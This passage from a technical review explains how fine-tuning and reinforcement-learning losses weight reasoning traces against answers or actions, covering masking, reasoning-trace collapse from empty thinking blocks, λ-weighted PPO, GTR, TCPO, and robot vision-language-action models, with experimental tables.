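An output without a readable ranking scored zero. On the four less familiar benchmarks, the joint-loss model failed this way on 2.3% to 14.5% of queries, and EKLAV on 0% to 2.5%. EKLAV scored higher on three of the four, but the joint-loss model leads on all four when failures are excluded. On OTT-QA, where the joint-loss model failed most often, excluding them raises its score from 83.2 to 97.3 and EKLAV's from 90.3 to 90.4. This adjustment favours the joint-loss model if its failures were mostly on difficult queries, but it suggests that much of EKLAV's advantage comes from producing readable rankings more often.

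A further test supports this explanation. When Singh and colleagues doubled the joint-loss model's output limit to 16,384 tokens on the four familiar benchmarks, its average rose to 67.9, slightly above EKLAV's. EKLAV's outputs on these benchmarks were at least about a third shorter, and reliably finishing within the limit is useful, but it is a different benefit from judging better which table is relevant.

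### Agents that call tools

*Execution-First Synthetic Tool-Use Trace Generation for LLM Agents* reports the largest gains from masking. It tested two Qwen3.5 models, with 4 and 9 billion parameters, that could already reason before acting. Each model trained on the same 1,000 examples, with either the joint loss or the reasoning masked, and then attempted 200 new tasks of at most eight turns each.

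| Model | Measure | Before fine-tuning | Joint loss | Decision-only loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | Tasks with a final answer | 41.0% | 35.0% | 59.5% |
| | Word overlap with the reference (0–1) | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| | Tool calls per task | 6.4 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 9B | Tasks with a final answer | 53.5% | 17.5% | 86.0% |
| | Word overlap with the reference (0–1) | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| | Tool calls per task | 5.5 | 6.7 | 4.0 |

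The completion rate counts any final answer, right or wrong. If a missing answer counts as zero overlap, the answers the 9B model gave after joint training had an average overlap of about 0.29, compared with 0.16 after decision-only training. For the 4B model, the figures are 0.29 and 0.25. Most of the benefit of masking therefore came from getting the agent to finish. The figures don't show that the joint loss improved the answers, because the models may have answered only the easier tasks after joint training.

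After joint training, the 9B model made more tool calls, and almost all of them ran without errors. It had only eight turns, so it may often have kept calling tools until it had no turn left for an answer.

The mask also removed less supervision here than it would in a mathematics problem, because the decision-only loss still covered every tool call. In the parity problem, by contrast, masking the trace removes every intermediate step from the loss.

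### Removing the trace from the target

Once the trace is gone from both the context and the target, the model learns to answer without working. Ali and Hossain measured the consequences with 1,030 Bangla mathematics problems and traces from GPT-5.4. They tested each model on 291 problems from the same source and on up to 432 problems from a separate collection of school-textbook questions, after checking that none of these overlapped with the training data. Accuracy was as follows, in per cent:

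| Model | Same source: direct-answer | Same source: joint | Textbook: before fine-tuning | Textbook: direct-answer | Textbook: joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.5 | 47.4 | 68.8 | 46.5 | 66.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47.1 | 44.0 | 58.6 | 37.7 | 65.8 |
| Mathstral-7B | 48.8 | 43.6 | 25.7 | 26.2 | 49.8 |
| GanitLLM-4B | 29.6 | 48.1 | 67.2 | 45.1 | 72.1 |

On problems from the same source, only GanitLLM did significantly better with traces. When Ali and Hossain repeated the Qwen comparison with a second random seed, Qwen scored 11 points higher with the direct-answer loss. On the textbook problems, however, all four models scored 20 to 28 points higher with the joint loss, and the direct-answer loss left three of them less accurate than before fine-tuning.

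The gap between direct-answer training and joint training was wider on problems with more steps. On one-step textbook problems, Qwen scored 57% after direct-answer training and 72% after joint training. On three-step problems, it scored 26% and 62%.

Part of this loss may be reversible. After direct-answer training, the models wrote only 7 to 26 tokens per problem on average, so they had almost no room to work anything out. They may have lost some of their ability to solve the problems, or they may have stopped using it. Prompting them to reason before answering would help tell these explanations apart, but the study has no such test.

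Human ratings suggest that the joint loss preserved the quality of the models' reasoning without improving it. Annotators rated the logic of the traces on a scale from 0 to 2, and the average was 1.00 before fine-tuning and 0.94 after joint training, which is not a significant difference. The language of the outputs changed clearly, with the share mainly in Bangla rising from 1% to 92%. Accuracy overstated the quality of the reasoning, since about three in ten correct answers followed reasoning that the annotators judged invalid.

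*Masked Self-Distillation* includes a similar comparison for graph colouring, where the model must colour a graph's points so that no two connected points share a colour. The training graphs needed three or four colours. Qwen3-4B was trained on either full traces and solutions or solutions alone, all generated by the same model in its reasoning mode.

| Test, accuracy in % | Fine-tuning on trace and solution | Fine-tuning on solution alone |
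|---|---|---|
| Graphs like those in training | 95.4 | 88.7 |
| Random graphs needing six colours | 55.9 | 11.4 |
| GSM8K word problems | 84.8 | 0.0 |

Without traces, the model still learned to colour familiar graphs in about 68 tokens, but this skill barely transferred to harder graphs. On GSM8K, the model kept generating text until it reached the token limit. Testing only on familiar problems would have missed most of the damage, as it would have in the Bangla study.

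The paper's main method loses less when it removes the trace. The student copy generates its own response to the question and trains on that text instead of on fixed solutions. At each token, training moves the student's probabilities towards those of the frozen teacher copy, which also receives some or all of the trace.

When the teacher was given the first 70% of the trace, the student scored 97.5% on familiar graphs and 79.5% on the six-colour graphs, with much shorter outputs than after fine-tuning on full traces. When the teacher was given the whole trace, the student wrote only a solution and its score on familiar graphs fell to 11.5%, although it still scored 87% on GSM8K. Graph colouring evidently required some written working.

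The same full masking worked well when the model trained on GSM8K. The trained model scored about 92%, compared with 94% for the original model in its reasoning mode, and used roughly an eighth of the tokens. The original model already scored 86% with its reasoning mode off. A GSM8K solution of nearly 300 tokens also has room for a few lines of arithmetic, while a colouring solution of about 70 tokens has room for little beyond the list of colours. Removing the trace may reduce accuracy only slightly when the model can do the necessary working in its answer.

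### Whose trace, and what the student could already do

The student's starting ability explains part of the disagreement about masking. Chen and colleagues trained models that had not yet learned to produce long reasoning, and the mask removed their only direct training in it. The tool-using agents already had a reasonably effective way of reasoning, so the joint loss could replace it with something worse. Shi and colleagues also used some models that had only been pretrained, but their tasks were grade-school arithmetic and multiple-choice science, which need much less working than AIME problems.

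The task matters as well as the model's starting ability. Singh and colleagues also tried EKLAV on mathematics, in 29 comparisons across five model families and seven benchmarks. It was less accurate than the baseline in 23 of them and averaged 5.9 points lower across all 29, although its traces were shorter in 25. They give only these summary figures, so the result is preliminary. It fits their passage-ranking results for Qwen3-8B, where EKLAV did worse than the joint loss in only one subject area, which involved mathematical theorems. They suggest that the teacher's traces in that area may contain procedures worth imitating, such as how to structure a proof or apply a theorem.

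Where the trace comes from probably matters too. For the tool-use data, a language model wrote the reasoning after the tools had run, to explain how the recorded calls led to the answer. An agent partway through a task doesn't yet know what its calls will return, so imitating these explanations may teach it to make claims it has no basis for. The paper gives this after-the-fact reasoning as a possible cause of the joint loss's poor results. *Why2Speak* avoids the problem by training on the model's own traces.

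None of these experiments varied the origin of the traces while keeping the student and the task the same. A more direct test would train the same model separately on two sets of traces for the same problems, one written by a teacher while solving them and the other written by the same teacher after seeing the answers. If the joint loss did harm only with the second set, the cause would be the traces themselves rather than their inclusion in the loss.

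## What happens when the training data has answers but no reasoning?

A developer adapting a reasoning model to a new task often has only questions and answers, with no reasoning trace to score or mask. Fine-tuning on such data can teach the model to stop reasoning, a failure that Twist and colleagues call *reasoning-trace collapse*. The collapse comes from how the training text represents the missing trace.

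### How a missing trace becomes a target

When an example has no reasoning trace, some chat templates insert an empty reasoning block, and others leave out the markers that open and close that block.

An empty block is in effect a trace of length zero, and ordinary training scores it along with the answer:

loss = −log p(empty block | x) − log p(y | x, empty block)

Suppose the model initially leaves its reasoning block empty with probability 0.001. Including the empty block in the loss then adds 6.9 nats per example. If training raises the probability to 0.99, the added loss falls to 0.01 nats, but the model now skips its reasoning 99 times in 100. It can learn this quickly because the empty block is the same in every example, while the answers differ.

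*Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) explains that the template for Qwen3 models turns thinking off by placing an empty thinking block at the start of the response, and that their original training taught them to answer directly after it. If fine-tuning counts the block's tokens in the likelihood, the model learns to produce the empty block itself and so skip reasoning, even when the user has left thinking on.

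Leaving the markers out has a similar effect. The first word of the answer then appears where the opening marker would normally go. The probabilities at any position add up to 1, so making that word more likely makes the marker less likely.

Masking the empty block keeps only the second term of the loss, so training doesn't directly reward the model for producing an empty block. But the trained model will write a trace before answering, and the new data has no answers that follow a trace. What the model learned about the task from that data can affect its answers only through the weights it uses both with and without a trace.

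### The chemistry experiment

Twist and colleagues fine-tuned four open reasoning models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 2,674 chemistry questions. The training responses had no reasoning block, but they explained each answer before stating it, so a model that stopped producing a reasoning trace could still do some reasoning in its response. They tested the models on 256 questions each from held-out chemistry problems, GSM8K and the EvalPlus programming tasks.

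Their main measure is the *valid reasoning rate*, the share of outputs with a complete, non-empty trace that a program can separate from the answer. The other outputs have an empty trace, no trace, or a truncated trace that never closes. They also calculated accuracy for only the outputs with valid reasoning. If the valid reasoning rate falls while this accuracy holds steady, the model has probably started to skip its reasoning without getting worse at it. That inference could be wrong, because a model might keep reasoning only on the questions that are easy for it.

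Each cell below gives the valid reasoning rate and then overall accuracy, both in per cent at the end of training and averaged over two runs. "Block masked" means the loss excluded only the empty block, and "block and prompt masked" means it also excluded the question.

| Test and model | Before | No markers | Empty block | Block masked | Block and prompt masked | Teacher traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
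| Chemistry: Qwen3-8B | 73 / 29 | 0 / 52 | 0 / 54 | 81 / 43 | 83 / 45 | 99 / 51 |
| Chemistry: Nemotron-7B | 73 / 34 | 0 / 54 | 0 / 51 | 75 / 44 | 82 / 50 | 98 / 45 |
| Chemistry: Llama-R1-8B | 57 / 32 | 0 / 55 | 71 / 43 | 62 / 42 | 54 / 39 | 98 / 55 |
| Chemistry: Olmo-3-7B | 84 / 24 | 59 / 20 | 62 / 23 | 62 / 21 | 71 / 32 | 24 / 11 |
| GSM8K: Qwen3-8B | 98 / 95 | 96 / 96 | 60 / 80 | 100 / 97 | 100 / 97 | 100 / 97 |
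| GSM8K: Nemotron-7B | 100 / 95 | 99 / 92 | 100 / 93 | 100 / 95 | 100 / 93 | 100 / 93 |
| GSM8K: Llama-R1-8B | 94 / 86 | 59 / 70 | 100 / 70 | 100 / 72 | 99 / 78 | 100 / 68 |
| GSM8K: Olmo-3-7B | 100 / 97 | 45 / 41 | 80 / 75 | 69 / 65 | 53 / 50 | 22 / 21 |

With 256 questions per test, many of these figures are uncertain by six or seven points either way, so small differences between neighbouring columns mean little.

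On chemistry, Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B stopped reasoning entirely in both formats, while their accuracy rose to 51–54% (Twist and colleagues give 50–57% in their text). A developer who checked only chemistry accuracy would have thought the training run was successful. With empty blocks, Qwen3-8B's valid reasoning rate fell quickly, to about 10% after 400 training steps and 0% by step 700, roughly one pass through the data.

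Losing the reasoning trace did not measurably lower accuracy on the chemistry questions themselves. Qwen3-8B scored 54% without reasoning and 51% after training on teacher traces, when it reasoned almost every time. The original model scored 29%, and part of the gain came from finishing responses, because 27% of the original model's outputs had truncated traces and scored zero.

The damage can spread to other tasks. After training with empty reasoning blocks, Qwen3-8B produced valid reasoning in 60% of its responses on GSM8K. Its accuracy was 80% overall, but 98% when it produced valid reasoning. Twist and colleagues take such results as a sign that the models had become less likely to reason, not worse at reasoning. In a small check, GPT-5-mini judged 94 of 100 valid traces correct before fine-tuning and 92 of 100 afterwards.

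Most of the lost accuracy, however, came from truncated traces, which the model began but never closed. On GSM8K, about 22% of Qwen3-8B's outputs had an empty trace and 18% had a truncated one. Truncated outputs scored zero, so the correct answers without valid reasoning must have come from outputs with empty traces. About 93% of those outputs were correct, so the model could evidently solve most grade-school problems without a trace.

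The valid reasoning rate can stay high even when a model's reasoning becomes less effective. After training with empty blocks, Llama-R1-8B, a Llama model trained on traces from DeepSeek-R1, produced validly formatted reasoning on every GSM8K question, but its accuracy fell from 86% to 70%.

### Empty blocks or no markers

The better format depended on the model. On GSM8K, Qwen3-8B kept 96% valid reasoning with no markers but only 60% with empty blocks. Llama-R1-8B and Olmo-3-7B did better with empty blocks, and the format made little difference to Nemotron-7B. Qwen3's default template inserts the empty block and the other three models' templates omit the markers, so the default was the worse choice for every model except Nemotron-7B.

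One plausible explanation is that an empty reasoning block already turns off reasoning in Qwen3. In a model without such a switch, training on empty blocks may at least preserve the tendency to open a reasoning block. The experiment does not test this explanation.

### Masks compared with teacher traces

Both masks prevented most of the collapse in Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B. They kept valid reasoning at 75% or more on chemistry and at essentially 100% on GSM8K, without any new data. But Qwen3-8B improved less on chemistry with the masks, reaching 43–45% compared with 54% when the empty block was scored. This would be expected if some of what the model learned after an empty block did not carry over to answers that follow a trace. Nemotron-7B lost little when the prompt was also masked, scoring 50%.

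As an alternative, Twist and colleagues added traces to the data. They gave GPT-5-mini each question with its answer and asked for a short summary of the steps between them. This produced traces for 90% of the examples, and the rest had none. Training on the joint loss with these traces raised valid reasoning on chemistry to 98% or 99% for three models. The traces were after-the-fact explanations, and the tool-use study in the previous section suggested that such explanations might have harmed its agents. Here they mostly restored the format, and the three models' chemistry accuracy ranged from 45% to 55%.

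Teacher traces were the worst option for Olmo-3-7B. Its valid reasoning rate on GSM8K fell to 22%, although 96% of the answers that followed valid reasoning were correct. All outputs without valid reasoning had truncated traces. In the run that Twist and colleagues examined, none of these truncated outputs had reached the length limit, so the model was ending its response before closing the reasoning block.

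Olmo's template might explain some of its failures. It puts the opening marker in the prompt, so the model can't skip the reasoning block. A model that has learned to answer straight away would write its answer inside the open block and stop, and the scoring program would count that as a truncated trace. This could account for the early stopping after training without markers, but the teacher's traces did contain closing markers. Twist and colleagues suggest an interaction with Olmo's earlier reinforcement learning, but their experiments don't establish this.

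### How far the result extends

Reasoning suffered less on programming than on mathematics. Valid reasoning on EvalPlus stayed near its original level for most models, although Llama-R1-8B's fell from 91% to 69% after training without markers. When Twist and colleagues instead trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics or code, its reasoning collapsed most clearly in the subject it was trained on. Qwen3-14B's reasoning also collapsed on chemistry, and both masks protected it. These extra tests used one run each. Lower learning rates delayed the loss of reasoning but also slowed learning on the new task.

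All of these models are small and were trained with LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to a frozen model. Results might differ with full fine-tuning or much larger models. A valid trace may also be incorrect or have no influence on the answer.

*GRADE* (2026), a study of models that evaluate AI tutors, reports a similar failure. Thinking mode made almost no difference before fine-tuning, but after LoRA fine-tuning, turning it on lowered one score from 0.72 to 0.22. The model's reasoning was empty, and it wrote out mathematical solutions instead of giving a label. Training on augmented data brought the score back to 0.72. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites several studies in which models fine-tuned without reasoning traces became much less accurate or generalised poorly. The rise in chemistry accuracy may therefore not carry over to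 other tasks.

### What published training recipes do

The simplest remedy is to ignore the loss on empty thinking blocks when the data has no reasoning traces. ModelScope's *Qwen3 Best Practice* recommends a setting that does this. Qwen's *ms swift* guide gives the same advice, but also suggests the alternative of adding the command that turns thinking off to every training question. The model can then learn to associate the empty block with the command rather than with questions in general.

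According to Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the library's training template for Qwen3 includes a thinking block in every assistant turn. If the data has no reasoning trace, that block would be empty, and a loss on the full assistant messages would count it. Masking only the prompt does not prevent this, because the empty block is part of the response.

JetBrains avoids the conflict by training two separate versions of its coding model. The *Mellum 2 Technical Report* (Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues, 2026) describes a Thinking version, which reasons before answering, and an Instruct version, which answers directly. Both start from the same base model and the same mix of data. JetBrains trains the Thinking version only on conversations that include a reasoning trace. For the Instruct version, it removes the traces and computes the loss on every assistant turn.

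The Thinking version's loss covers only the last turn and its trace. To use the earlier turns as well, Kojic and colleagues make up to five training samples from each long conversation, each with a different turn as its target. A conversation with three replies could give three samples, ending at the first, second and third reply.

Scoring only the last turn also helps prevent a less obvious cause of collapse. Some chat templates delete old reasoning to save space. The template for *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), an NVIDIA model, drops the reasoning traces from previous turns whenever a new user message arrives, so earlier replies look like answers without reasoning. If the loss included those replies, a dataset full of good traces could still train the model to skip its reasoning.

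NVIDIA wants a single model that can reason or answer directly, so it includes some examples without reasoning traces. It removed the traces from a random 10% of samples for *Nemotron 3 Nano* and from 3% for *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), a larger model. These examples differ from the chemistry data in two ways that probably matter. They are a small minority, and they belong to a mode that the user can turn on or off through the chat template.

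The way a recipe averages its loss affects how much a minority of conversations without reasoning traces counts. *Nemotron 3 Super* first averages the loss over all output tokens in a batch. In a second stage, it averages within each conversation and then across conversations, because the first method alone had harmed performance on tasks with long inputs and short outputs. In a hypothetical batch of 100 conversations, 97 have 10,000 output tokens each, and the other 3 have no traces and only 300 output tokens each. Those 3 supply 0.09% of the weight under the first method and 3% under the second.

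Mixing the two kinds of data can also cause the opposite failure, in which the model reasons even when the user has asked it not to. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) reports that this happened because thinking examples are longer and so dominated the training. To fix it, the developers gave every training prompt two responses, one with a trace and one without, so that only the mode instruction indicates which kind should follow. Thinking responses still supplied about 13 times as many tokens as non-thinking ones.

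*Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (Sandha, Bansal and Sundararajan, 2026) presents a recipe for coding agents that leaves the reasoning out of the likelihood, even though the training data contains teacher traces. The loss covers only the marker that closes the reasoning, the tool call and the marker that ends the turn. These action tokens make up less than 6% of the training text, the reasoning in the same turns makes up 11%, and the rest is context. The marker that closes the reasoning always follows a full trace, so the model learns when to stop reasoning without being rewarded for stopping immediately.

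A mask alone would leave the reasoning free to drift, so Sandha and colleagues add a penalty. For each training sequence, they compute R, the average over reasoning tokens of the log-probability under the original model minus the log-probability under the new one. The penalty is then:

penalty = e^R − R − 1

It is zero when R is zero and grows as R moves away from zero in either direction, reaching about 0.005 at R = 0.1 and 0.149 at R = 0.5. Because R is an average, a rise in the probability of some reasoning tokens can cancel a fall in others. Sandha and colleagues accept this cancellation because small numerical differences shift the probabilities of individual tokens even when the model's behaviour has not changed.

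Their 120-billion-parameter model improved from 60.7 to 69.1 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line tasks, and reasoned about as much per step as the original. Their main controlled comparison changed how training handled the rounding of the weights and kept this loss fixed, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from leaving the reasoning out of the likelihood.

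## Can the reasoning be given its own weight or its own loss?

The joint loss and the decision-only loss are two settings of one dial. Put a weight λ on the reasoning term:

weighted loss = −log p(y | x, z) − λ · log p(z | x)

Setting λ to 1 gives the joint loss, and setting it to 0 gives the decision-only loss. Values in between keep some direct training on the trace while reducing its share of the loss. The two-stage SFTKey method switches λ from 1 to 0 partway through training.

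Multiplying a log-probability by λ is the same as raising the probability to the power λ. For trace 1 in the two-trace case, the loss at λ = 0.5 is −log(0.7^0.5 × 0.9), or 0.284, which lies between the decision-only loss of 0.105 and the joint loss of 0.462. The number inside the logarithm, 0.753, is not the probability of any event, so the weighted loss is no longer strictly a likelihood.

When traces are long, the two terms are the same size only if λ is very small. In the earlier example of a 1,000-token response, where the decision supplied 2.6% of the loss, λ would have to be about 0.027.

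### An action probability for PPO

An early use of the weight came from reinforcement learning. In *Fine-Tuning Large Vision-Language Models as Decision-Making Agents via Reinforcement Learning*, Zhai, Bai and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter model that reads images as well as text. The model played small games with numbers and cards and did household tasks in the ALFWorld simulator. At each step it wrote a short reasoning trace, which they call a thought, and then an action. A program extracted the action and passed only the action to the game.

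They used *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), a policy-gradient algorithm that limits how far each update can move the model. PPO compares the probability of an action under the current model with its probability under the slightly older model that chose it. A conventional game-playing network outputs action probabilities directly, but a language model outputs probabilities for text. An action's true probability is its marginal likelihood over all possible thoughts, which is intractable to compute.

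Zhai and colleagues objected to substituting the probability of the whole output, thought and action together, because the thought would dominate that probability even though only the action affects the game. Their measurements, averaged over 1,000 samples per task, appear below with the best success rate during training for models with and without thoughts.

| Task | Log-probability of thought | Log-probability of action | Success with thoughts | Success without |
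|---|---|---|---|---|
| NumberLine (step a number towards a target) | −3.4 | 0.0 | 89.4% | 26.9% |
| Blackjack | −2.2 | 0.0 | 40.2% | 40.4% |
| EZPoints (make 12 from two cards) | −9.0 | 0.0 | 50.0% | 29.9% |
| Points24 (make 24 from four cards) | −37.6 | 0.0 | 2.3% | 0% |
| ALFWorld | −20.3 | −0.4 | 21.7% | 16.3% |

Zhai and colleagues therefore scaled down the thought's part:

log-probability of action = λ · log p(thought) + log p(action | thought)

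They tested several values of λ on NumberLine. Training worked with λ between 0.3 and 0.5 but failed at 0.1 and below and at 0.7 and above. For the main experiments they chose 0.5 on the card and number games and 0.2 on ALFWorld.

They say that high values of λ fail because the thought dominates, and that low values fail because the reasoning loses its effect on training. The table suggests a more specific reason for the failure at low values. A log-probability that rounds to 0.0 corresponds to a probability above 0.95, so the model's action was nearly settled once it had written a thought. Near-certain tokens carry almost no gradient, so the model had to change its thoughts in order to change its actions, and a λ near zero removes most of the direct training that could change those thoughts.

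The failure at high values of λ is harder to explain by the size of the thought's contribution alone. With λ = 0.5, the thought on Points24 would still contribute −18.8, against roughly zero for the action, so that weight would not come close to balancing the two. The test covered only NumberLine, which has two possible actions and some of the shortest thoughts, so the range from 0.3 to 0.5 may not suit longer reasoning.

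### What λ does inside the ratio

PPO never uses the action's log-probability by itself. It uses a ratio of new to old probabilities, so the absolute sizes in the table cancel and only the changes remain. Putting the weighted formula into that ratio gives:

ratio = [p_new(thought) / p_old(thought)]^λ × [p_new(action | thought) / p_old(action | thought)]

PPO multiplies the ratio by the *advantage*, which measures how much better the outcome was than expected. It also clips the ratio to a narrow range, often 0.8 to 1.2. If the outcome was better than expected and the ratio is above 1.2, the example stops contributing to the gradient.

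Suppose an update makes each token of a 50-token thought 1% more probable and leaves the action's probability unchanged. The thought's probability rises by a factor of 1.01^50, or 1.64. With λ = 1 the ratio is 1.64, well above the limit. With λ = 0.5 it is 1.28, still too high, and with λ = 0.2 it is 1.10, within the range. Because the thought and action share one ratio, small changes across the tokens of a long thought can remove the training signal for the action too.

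The weight therefore multiplies the gradient on the thought's tokens by λ and also delays the point at which clipping stops the update. The NumberLine test can't separate these effects. The exact policy gradient gives thought and action the same weight because the model sampled both, so any λ below 1 biases the update in exchange for stability.

Many later methods avoid the shared ratio. *DeepThinkVLA* (Yin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) trains a robot-control model with an objective that gives every token its own ratio and clips each ratio separately. In the example above, each thought token would have a ratio of 1.01 and each action token a ratio of 1, so clipping would affect none of them. All tokens in an attempt share one advantage, computed by comparing the attempt's reward with those of other attempts at the same task.

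Separate ratios solve the clipping problem without a λ, but they don't correct the imbalance in length. That imbalance was mild for Yin and colleagues because each decision contained 70 action tokens (ten time steps with seven numbers each), and they prompted for at most 50 words in their main reasoning annotations. A developer with longer traces could add a λ to the terms for the reasoning tokens, which would change only those tokens' weight.

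### When only the action earns a reward

The training by Zhai and colleagues did not improve the model's success rate on Points24, which was 2.6% before reinforcement learning and 2.3% after it. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *GTR*, found that the model had come to write nearly the same thought whatever the cards were, such as a plan to append "10" to the formula, and then took an action that didn't fit. They call this *thought collapse*. A 13-billion-parameter model collapsed in the same way, and doubling the training to 30,000 steps did not help.

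The likelihood included the thoughts throughout, with weight λ, but the reward depended only on the action. An update therefore treated a sensible thought and a nonsensical one the same if the same outcome followed. On the easier games, which usually take no more than five steps, the outcome was informative enough and collapse was rare. Points24 can take more than ten steps to solve, and the model almost never solved it.

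GTR, short for Guided Thought Reinforcement, adds a separate loss on the thoughts. Each training step goes as follows:

1. The model writes a thought and an action.
2. GPT-4o checks whether the thought read the image correctly and reasoned correctly, and rewrites it if not. On Points24 it can call a program that finds formulas equal to 24.
3. The game carries out the model's own action and returns a reward.
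4. The update adds the PPO loss on the model's output to an ordinary next-token loss on the corrected thought.

total loss = PPO loss − log p(corrected thought | game state)

Corrections accumulate in a growing dataset, and the next-token loss is computed on all of them. Without this accumulation, the model improved early and then stalled, probably because it forgot earlier corrections.

| Task, success in % | Before reinforcement learning | PPO with action rewards | GTR |
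|---|---|---|---|
| Points24 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 17.5 |
| EZPoints | 39.0 | 48.0 | 94.5 |
| NumberLine | 59.5 | 90.5 | 100.0 |
| Blackjack | 25.5 | 40.1 | 41.3 |
| ALFWorld, images only | 6 | 4 | 17 |

The comparison with plain PPO somewhat overstates the benefit of the extra loss, because GTR also rewarded correct formatting and ended hopeless games early. A version with the thought loss and no reinforcement learning is more informative. It reached 11.0% on Points24 although no loss applied to its actions, so better thoughts alone improved its play. Adding the reward raised this to 17.5%. GPT-4o, which corrected the model's thoughts, scored only 13.5% with the same program, so the model was doing more than copying GPT-4o.

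Wei and colleagues also tried several alternatives, all of which did worse. Gradually fading out the thought loss, so that the model would imitate first and explore later, led to worse performance and renewed signs of collapse. When a model scored each thought with a number instead of rewriting it, the average reward rose but the success rate did not. Without the program, GPT-4o's corrections were unreliable, and the model being trained did not improve.

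The most relevant variant applied the imitation loss to the actions as well as the thoughts. It failed to match GTR because GPT-4o sometimes approved an action that contradicted the thought before it. The imitation loss and the game's reward then favored different actions. Restricting the imitation loss to the thoughts meant that only the game's reward was used to train the actions.

### Weighting a thought by the action that follows

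GTR needs a stronger model to supply corrections. Jiao, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *TCPO*, adjust the weight on each thought using only the model's own probabilities. They collect pairs of responses and mark the one with the better outcome as preferred. Training then makes the preferred response more probable relative to the original model, following a method called direct preference optimisation. The score of a response is:

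score = p(action | thought) × log [p_new(thought) / p_original(thought, action)]

loss = −log σ(β · [score of preferred − score of rejected])

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the loss responds to the difference. The action's probability acts as a λ that varies from one example to the next. A thought counts almost fully if the action after it had probability 0.95, and half if the action had probability 0.5. The rationale is that an improbable action depends more on chance, so its outcome is weaker evidence about the thought. This formula approximates one in which the action's probability is inside the logarithm, and the two agree when that probability is close to 1.

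Jiao and colleagues train the thoughts directly and add a second term, with its own weight κ, that penalises changes in the probability of the action given the thought. They want to preserve the link between thought and action because, without the penalty, their model often wrote a plausible thought and then took an invalid action. Sandha and colleagues did the reverse with their coding agents, training the actions and penalising drift in the reasoning.

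On ALFWorld, TCPO succeeded on 26.7% of tasks, compared with 20.0% for PPO. A related preference method without TCPO's probability weighting or penalty scored 22.1%. Using only the weighting gave 23.0% and using only the penalty gave 23.1%, so most of the gain appeared only when the two were combined. Setting the penalty's strength, κ, to 0.1 worked well, but setting it to 1 lowered performance.

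The results on the games are less convincing. TCPO averaged 42.9% and PPO 42.7%, and TCPO did much worse on NumberLine, scoring 70.0% against PPO's 89.4%. A second comparison in the same paper lists PPO's average as 32.8%, but only 42.7% matches the individual scores. The weighting may have had little effect on these games, because Zhai and colleagues measured action probabilities near 1 on them, which would give every thought nearly the same weight.

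### Reasoning as a second prediction task

The extra loss is older than these agents. In *Distilling step-by-step!* (2023), Hsieh, Li and colleagues trained small models on two tasks for each question. One was to give the answer, and the other was to write a rationale supplied by a larger model:

two-task loss = −log p(y | x, no trace) − λ · log p(z | x)

The first term is the direct-answer loss, so the model predicts the answer without the rationale in its context and can't copy the answer from it. The model can also skip the rationale at test time. Training on rationales can therefore improve the answers only through the weights that the two tasks share. Reward models that write a critique before giving a verdict can also be trained with separate losses, with a language-modelling loss on the critique and another loss on the verdict.

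DeepThinkVLA shows that nearly all of the benefit of training on reasoning can come through shared weights. On LIBERO, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, supervised training without reasoning gave a success rate of 92.7%, and supervised training with reasoning gave 96.8%. When Yin and colleagues removed the reasoning at test time, apparently from that same supervised model, it still scored 96.5% and ran eight times as fast. The model still used the trace when it had one, because random reasoning lowered the score to 85.1%.

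Reinforcement learning raised the reasoning model's average only to 97.0%, and the model without reasoning rose to 93.8%. It helped more on RoboTwin 2.0, a harder benchmark, where it added 6.8 points.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *CoTinyVLA*, apply the idea to a robot model with only 0.9 billion parameters. They cite *Distilling step-by-step!* as a precedent, but their model writes its reasoning before acting. It writes a plan of subgoals once per task, and before each group of eight movements it fills in three fixed slots: the current phase of the plan, the state of the gripper and the next action. A 35-billion-parameter teacher model writes the training labels for the reasoning, and the labels for the movements come from recorded demonstrations.

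loss = 1.0 × error in the movements + 0.1 × next-token loss on the reasoning

The slots keep the reasoning short. After the plan, the model writes about 26 reasoning tokens for every 56 movement numbers, so the usual imbalance in length disappears. The slots also limit the extra loss to facts that matter for the next movement, and the robot's sensors supply a hint for the gripper label. The movement loss measures distances between numbers, while the reasoning loss measures log-probabilities, so weights of 1.0 and 0.1 do not mean that the reasoning has a tenth of the influence.

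Lee and colleagues tested the value of the reasoning by removing parts of it and retraining the model. They used the Spatial tasks of LIBERO-Plus, which change the camera angle, the lighting, the robot's starting position and other conditions.

| Reasoning in training | All tasks | Changed starting position | Changed object layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan and slots | 87.6% | 67.1% | 85.2% |
| Slots only | 86.3% | 62.6% | 82.6% |
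| Plan only | 85.4% | 58.6% | 80.3% |
| None | 84.2% | 56.3% | 79.5% |

The overall benefit of 3.4 points is modest and comes mostly when the robot or the objects start in unfamiliar positions. Each version was trained only once, so the smaller differences could be chance. The experiment used only a weight of 0.1, so it can't show whether 0.1 is a good choice.

Changing the reasoning of an already trained model did far more damage. Over 40 test episodes on the original LIBERO tasks, success fell from 100% to 60% with an empty plan and to 55% with a plan for a different task. With no reasoning, it fell to zero, partly because this shifted the position from which the model reads out its movements. A model trained with reasoning comes to rely on it, even though it could have learned to act without it. Yin and colleagues found the opposite when they removed the trace, so a developer who wants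 to drop the reasoning at test time has to check that the model still makes the right decision without it.

### Weights that follow the difficulty

All of these methods separate the trace from the decision. *Disentangling Reasoning Tokens and Boilerplate Tokens For Language Model Fine-tuning* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) instead separates boilerplate, which is easy to predict, from tokens that depend on the particular request. In its tool-use data, the boilerplate includes stock phrases such as "I should call", which make up much of the trace, and tool names that the action often repeats from the trace.

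The method identifies boilerplate automatically. It shuffles 1% of the data so that responses no longer match their questions, then fine-tunes a copy of the model on this shuffled set. The copy can learn only what all responses have in common, so the tokens that become easier for it to predict are boilerplate.

The weights then change during training. The group with the higher loss gets more weight:

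weight of task-specific tokens = e^(L_s/τ) / (e^(L_s/τ) + e^(L_b/τ))

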